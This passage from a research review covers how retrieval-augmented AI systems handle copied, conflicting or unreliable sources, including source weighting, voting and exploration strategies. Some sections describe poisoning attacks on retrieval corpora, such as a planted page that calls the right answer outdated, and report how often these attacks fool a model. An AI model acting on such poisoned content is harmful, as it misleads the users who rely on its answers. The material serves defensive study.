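MMR had almost no effect, as expected with λ so close to 1. Searching separately for ten model-written subquestions helped on one collection and hurt on the other two, and the relevance of the results fell on all three. The same procedure worked much better with subquestions from the answer key, so the main difficulty was knowing what to ask. In the bridge example, the subquestion "What year do the council's records give?" might lead to the engineer's page, but someone would have to suspect that the records matter before asking it.

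Ju and colleagues' own method, CoveR, does this work during training instead. The training data cover about 90,000 search queries and include a language model's 24 million ratings of how well documents answered the queries' subquestions. Training moved each query's embedding closer to documents that answered at least half of its subquestions and away from documents that answered none.

Once trained, CoveR searches as quickly as an ordinary embedding model of the same size because it does not write or search for subquestions. It also found relevant documents about as well as the version trained only for relevance, with an average score of 50.2 on 13 standard search tests, compared with 50.1.

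Some of the improvement reflects a weak starting point. Qwen3-Embed-8B, an embedding model without coverage training, covered more than CoveR on all three collections, with scores of 69.5, 66.4 and 60.9. But it has over 50 times as many parameters, so coverage training may still be a way to improve a small model without much computation.

CoveR also scores each document separately, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge. It ranks pages higher when they answer more subquestions, so five pages that copy the same broad article can all rank at the top. The study evaluated only the retrieved documents and generated no answers, so it does not show whether better coverage would make a model more accurate or better calibrated.

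### Drawing on several collections

A system can also search different kinds of source, which can add variety in subject, date, format and publisher. Each collection needs its own index or search service, and the system has to decide which results to use.

The gain from adding collections can be modest when they overlap. *CompMix* (2023) is a set of questions that can be answered using a knowledge base (a database of facts) and text, tables and infoboxes from Wikipedia. An automatic check found the answer in the knowledge base for 80.7% of the questions, and in at least one of the four source types for 86.5%. For 54%, it appeared in at least three. These repeated answers may not be independent, since the text and infobox of one article may rely on the same reference. Similarly, Ross and colleagues' documents from five genres made answers easier to extract, but all described the same invented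 facts.

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in the Wild*, tested retrieval on MassiveDS, a very large collection that mixes many kinds of source. No single source was consistently the best, which would favor sending each question to the most suitable one. But the language models tested were poor at making that choice, so adding collections does not guarantee that a system will use the right one. Rerankers added little, although they help a lot on HotpotQA, and retrieval mainly helped smaller models.

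An alternative is to query several sources and compare the answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, built 15 retrievers from Google search, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and background text written by the model. The retrievers also differed in how they ranked, shortened and combined the results. On average, when a system got questions wrong with one retriever, it answered more than 16% of them correctly with another.

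Combining the strongest retriever with even the weakest could improve accuracy. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 62.2% correctly with the best retriever, which used Wikipedia, and 54.0% with the worst, which used a single search result. But with the worst retriever, it correctly answered 26% of the questions it had got wrong with the best. Choosing the better retriever for each question would have raised accuracy to about 72%.

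Some of these corrections came from chance differences in how the model read the text. Li and colleagues compared two retrievers that shared much of their material, in cases where both had found text containing the right answer. When the model failed to extract the answer from one retriever's text, it succeeded with the other's roughly 30% of the time. A second retriever can therefore correct a mistake without supplying any new evidence.

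Since no system can choose perfectly, Li and colleagues generate an answer with each retriever in a selected group and keep the answer most similar to the others. This multiplies the amount of searching and writing. They report that it substantially improved accuracy over a single retriever, but the method relies on the assumption that right answers resemble one another while wrong answers vary.

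That is reasonable for random reading errors, but it fails when the collections share a mistake. In the bridge example, the web search, the encyclopaedia and the model's own background text could all give the wrong year, 1931, and the vote would be unanimous.

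## Tests of methods that weigh sources and keep sampling new ones

A vote among sources fails when several of them repeat the same mistake. Adding more sources may not help, but a system can also change how much weight each one gets.

Suppose five web pages copy one source, which is right 60% of the time. A sixth page gives a different answer, taken from an independent source that is right 85% of the time. If only two answers are possible, the correct weight for an independent source with reliability p is its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. That weight is 0.41 for the copied source and 1.73 for the independent one.

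| How the system counts the copies | Weight of the copied answer | Weight of the other answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate sources | 2.03 | 1.73 | Copied answer, at 57% |
| One source | 0.41 | 1.73 | Other answer, at 79% |

The system has the exact values of both reliabilities in each case, so reliability information alone is not enough. The system also needs information about which sources depend on each other, and it usually has to estimate both reliability and dependence without correct answers to check against.

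### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, present RA-RAG, a system that estimates source reliability without labels. It searches each source separately and generates one answer per source, so a website with many pages on a subject still gets one vote. If a source's documents do not support its answer, RA-RAG changes that answer to "I don't know". It also merges answers with the same meaning.

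Before deployment, RA-RAG runs a set of test questions and estimates the reliability of its N sources as follows:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, treat the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. Score each source by the share w of its answers that match, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Set the source's new weight to Nw − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

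Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources that were right 60% of the time on average, each with material on 60% of the questions. RA-RAG beat both ordinary RAG and an unweighted vote, and its lead grew with the number of sources. In a harsher test, some of nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the rest 90%. The unweighted vote became much less accurate once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG stayed accurate.

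Querying every source takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG queries only the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the amount of text processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News results. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, compared with 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8% according to fact-checks. They expect the method to work less well on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to check against.

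The simulated sources had settings for reliability and coverage but none for copying, and copying can reverse the sources' estimated ranking. Suppose the six sources in the example above all answer every test question. The five copies always agree, so they win every vote and score 100%, although their true reliability is 60%. The independent source, whose true reliability is 85%, matches them only when both are right (0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51) or both are wrong (0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06), so it scores 57%. Repeating the procedure's steps does not change these scores.

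### Giving a dependent group one vote

Berti-Equille observed the same reversal among language models. She had thirteen agents, each a model with a particular prompt or set-up, answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The six agents that ran on Llama 3.2 were the weakest, with 43% to 49% of answers right, and the four that ran on Qwen2.5 were the strongest, with 76% to 83%. Dawid-Skene, a standard method that estimates agents' reliability from their agreement with one another, ranked the Llama group first. The method got 50.0% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% for a simple majority vote.

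Her own method, BP-TD, divides an agent's weight by the size of its group. In the example with the copied pages, dividing 2.03 by 5 would give 0.41, the same as counting the copies once. BP-TD groups agents either by their underlying model or by how often they give the same answer. It can also estimate each agent's reliability, but nearly all the gain came from the group weights.

Grouping by model raised accuracy on 160 MMLU questions from 62.4% to 71.6%. On a set of 10,000 questions, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%. The method made no significant difference on three other tests. On TruthfulQA, it was less accurate than majority voting, at 58.6% compared with 65.0%. Models from several families can share the misconceptions in that test, and discounting each family separately does not correct for this.

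To test what happens when most sources share an error, Berti-Equille added invented agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each of a set of science questions. Majority voting collapsed once they outnumbered the real agents. The result for BP-TD depended on how it found the group:

- **By underlying model.** Accuracy stayed at about 86% however many agents she added, provided they were labelled as sharing a model.
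- **By agreement.** When the invented agents had no common label, accuracy was about 72%.
- **By shared errors.** Accuracy was about 46%, because this way of detecting copies is circular when the copies are in the majority.

The same discount throws away useful votes when the group is right. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent, majority voting on MMLU improved from 61.2% to 80.8%, while BP-TD stayed at 71% to 72%.

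A few labels helped more than discounting did. Choosing the best single agent using 20 labelled questions gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for BP-TD.

### Looking up credibility

An operator can also take reliability ratings from experts. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The test used CONFACT, a set of 611 claims for which Google returned pages on both sides. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency reported this, and the BBC carried Pogba's denial.

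Accuracy is a poor measure here because 79.5% of the claims were false, so a system that always answered "No" would be right that often. A majority vote over separate answers to each paragraph was hardly better, at 79.5% to 79.9%. The researchers therefore also reported macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally. Majority voting scored only about 46 out of 100 on this measure.

Ratings helped most when the model received a description of each outlet along with the passage. Adding the description raised macro-F1 by up to 4.3 points for Llama 3.1 and 4.5 for Mistral when the prompt style was held constant, though some combinations did not improve. Ranking passages by the expert ratings reduced macro-F1 from 66.1 to 62.8 for Llama 3.1 and from 70.8 to 67.8 for Mistral. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible outlet may not have the most relevant evidence, and that removing less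 credible pages can also remove the contrast a model needs to recognise a false claim.

The ratings describe outlets one at a time, so they cannot show that two respected newspapers printed the same press release.

### Answering from each document separately

A system can limit how much damage any one document can do without estimating which sources are bad. In RobustRAG, a 2024 system, the model answers the question from each retrieved document alone, and an algorithm then combines the answers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) calls this approach "isolate-then-aggregate".

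The simplest version of the algorithm counts votes. Corrupting one document can move at most one vote from the right answer to a wrong one, so corrupting k documents reduces the right answer's lead by at most 2k votes. If eight of ten documents support the right answer and one supports a wrong answer, the lead is seven votes. The right answer still wins if any three documents are corrupted, but it could lose if four are.

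There is no such limit when a model reads all the documents together, because one document can change how the model interprets the others. For example, an attacker can plant a page that describes the correct answer as outdated. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of altered passages on a small system built on Llama 3.1 8B. It was fooled 0.4% of the time with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

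The limit on damage is based on the number of documents, regardless of where they came from. In the bridge example, answering from each page separately would produce five votes for 1931 from the copies and one for 1913 from the engineer's page. Reading the pages separately could even make the mistake harder to correct. The engineer's page explains that the other date is wrong, and a model reading all six pages together could use this explanation, but it wouldn't affect a vote count. Hwang and colleagues found that when sources varied in reliability, RobustRAG did worse than a simple vote with one answer per source, because RobustRAG relies on most retrieved documents being trustworthy.

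Separate answers also don't work for questions that require facts from two documents. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, use combinations of documents instead:

1. Retrieve K documents, somewhat more than the model needs.
2. Form every combination of n documents, and represent each combination by its documents' embeddings.
3. Find the combination at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of all combinations.
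4. Average the embeddings in that combination, giving more weight to documents closer to the question, and pass the result to the model.

The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poisoned documents. With ten documents, it can tolerate four poisoned ones if each combination contains one document (n = 1), two if n = 2, and one if n = 3. Larger combinations can bring together more facts, but each is more likely to include a poisoned document.

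Tan, Zheng and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO, a set of real search questions, when 20% of the retrieved texts are poisoned. Their method needs fewer calls to the language model than RobustRAG. However, its guarantee only limits how far poisoned documents can move the combined embedding, so it does not protect the answer if the right and wrong dates have almost the same embedding. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the guarantee requires clean and poisoned texts to be clearly separated in embedding space.

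Five copies among six documents would break the majority condition for any n. An attacker may find it hard to get that many poisoned pages into the top results, but an ordinary press release can easily produce five copies.

### Training a model to discount relayed reports

Even if a system can identify which reports are copies, its model still has to use that information. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Each prompt gives a yes/no question, such as whether a valve is open, along with a starting probability, each source's past record and a list of reports. Each report indicates whether its author made a new measurement or passed on an earlier one.

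In one example, the starting probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who was right in eight of ten past measurements, measures the valve and reports that it is open. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 84.8%. Cleo then repeats Ava's report without measuring the valve herself, so the probability should not change. If the model treated Cleo's report as an independent measurement of the same quality, the probability would rise to 94.4%.

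The training method, LQET, rewards a model for keeping its answer the same when a report only relays existing evidence. It also rewards the model for changing its answer by the amount Bayes' rule requires when a new observation arrives, no matter how many relayed reports came before. The comparison models learned from the correct probabilities for individual prompts, without these added constraints.

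The researchers then tested the models in a deterministic simulation of a feedback loop. In each of three rounds, the simulation turned the model's answer into a new report and added one to three simulated people who repeated it. The more confident the model was, the more people repeated its report. None of the reports contained new evidence, so any change in the model's log-odds was an error.

| Model | Average drift, comparison training | Average drift, LQET | Reduction |
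|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.33 | 0.38 | 71% |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.10 | 0.10 | 91% |

An upward drift of 1.33 would raise the probability in the valve example from 84.8% to about 95.5%, and a drift of 0.38 would raise it to about 89%. In a separate test with eight relays in a row, LQET reduced drift by 91% for Qwen and 89% for Phi.

The LQET models responded to new observations about as accurately as the comparison models, so their low drift did not come from ignoring all new reports. Another test used pairs of prompts in which the same person reported the same result, once as a copy and once as a new measurement. The comparison models showed only 3% to 7% of the difference that Bayes' rule requires between the two, so they almost ignored the stated provenance. The LQET models showed 77% to 78% of that difference.

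Both models were small, and the simulated people followed a fixed rule. LQET also performed much worse with unfamiliar starting probabilities and track records, where it reduced the error in responses to new evidence by only 11% to 14%, and the models' probabilities were slightly less accurate overall than the comparison models'.

The larger gap is that Huang and colleagues did not test prompts with missing or false provenance. The pages about the bridge do not mention the press release, so an LQET model would have no stated relay to discount.

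### Independent AI signals for each user

The simulated people in that experiment only repeated what they read. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models people who also have private impressions of their own. They judge one after another whether a news story is true, and each sees earlier users' judgments and an AI label that is the same for everyone.

If the AI is more accurate than a single user's impression, the first user rationally follows the AI. The second user learns nothing from that judgment about the first user's impression, so they follow the AI too, as does everyone after them. Sixty matching judgments then contain only one piece of evidence, the AI's label, and counting them as independent opinions is correlation neglect.

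Real users vary more in how much weight they give the AI. Lu and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 judgments and found that the average participant gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression, while about 20% gave it at least as much.

In exploratory simulations, the researchers replaced the shared label with an independent AI prediction for each user. Each group had 60 users, whose own impressions were right 70% of the time. In a mixed group, 40% of users gave the AI too much weight and 60% gave it too little.

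| Accuracy of the AI | Group right with one shared signal | Group right with independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 99% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% |

They also tested calling in an expert whenever a group was slow to agree, since slow agreement can mean the AI is wrong. This worked poorly in the mixed groups because users who trusted the AI too much made the groups agree quickly. With the more accurate AI, the expert was called in only 13% of cases.

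The large gains from separate signals depend on the predictions erring independently. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured average correlations of about 0.4 between different models' errors. With that correlation, 60 predictions are worth 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.4), or about 2.4 independent ones. The correlation could be higher if all the models retrieved the same pages. Giving each user a different AI product would therefore bring much smaller gains than the simulated ones, unless the products also drew on different evidence.

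### Exploring rarely used sources

Weighting can only adjust evidence the system already has, whereas exploration changes which evidence it receives. There are three common designs.

**A reserved share of searches.** In the earlier example, one source is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. A system that always uses the source with the better record so far has at least a 17% chance of settling on the worse one, which lowers accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. If it instead picks a source at random for 10% of questions, it uses the worse one for an extra 5% of questions in the long run, which lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point.

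In return, the system keeps testing both sources, so their records approach their true reliability and it eventually prefers the better one. After 1,000 questions, even the less-used source has been tested about 50 times. The system could gradually reduce the share of questions reserved for testing so that fewer go to the worse source, but it would then take longer to notice a change in quality, such as when a hacked account suddenly starts spreading false information, a danger Hwang and colleagues mention.

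**Randomised ranking.** The system fills four of its five places in the usual way and draws the last at random from the documents ranked fifth to 20th. In the bridge example, the engineer's page ranks ninth, so it has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the model in each search and a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 20 searches. However, the document ranked fifth usually loses its place, which matters if it contains a fact the answer needs. Documents ranked below 20th still have no chance of being selected.

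**Thompson sampling**, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores more when the system is less certain. For each source with s successes and f failures, the system draws a random number from a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which represents the plausible values of the source's reliability. It then uses the source with the highest number. A source with 0 successes in 1 try still has a 19% chance of beating one with 6 in 10. That chance gradually falls if the first source keeps failing.

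When the sources and their reliability do not change, the expected number of right answers lost to exploration grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of questions. The average loss per question therefore falls towards zero, although the early losses can be substantial.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these designs can correct a RAG system's confident error. Julka's partly random selection of passages is close to randomised ranking, but it could not reduce silent errors because the relevant searches had returned nothing. Xiao and Yu's instruction to look for opposing evidence also led some agents to neglected documents, but it did not guarantee that every source would be tried.

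The guarantees for the reserved share and Thompson sampling also assume that the system learns whether each source was right, which a RAG system rarely does. If it instead scores sources by whether they agree with its current answer, it will count the engineer's page as a failure every time that page appears. In the earlier example, this scoring gave 57% to a source that was right 85% of the time. More exploration would make that score more precise but wouldn't correct it.

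The feedback has to come from outside the loop, for example from people who check a small sample of answers. An operator could have them start with cases where a newly sampled document contradicts the usual ones. If the engineer's page came up even once, the checkers would have a reason to look at the council's records.
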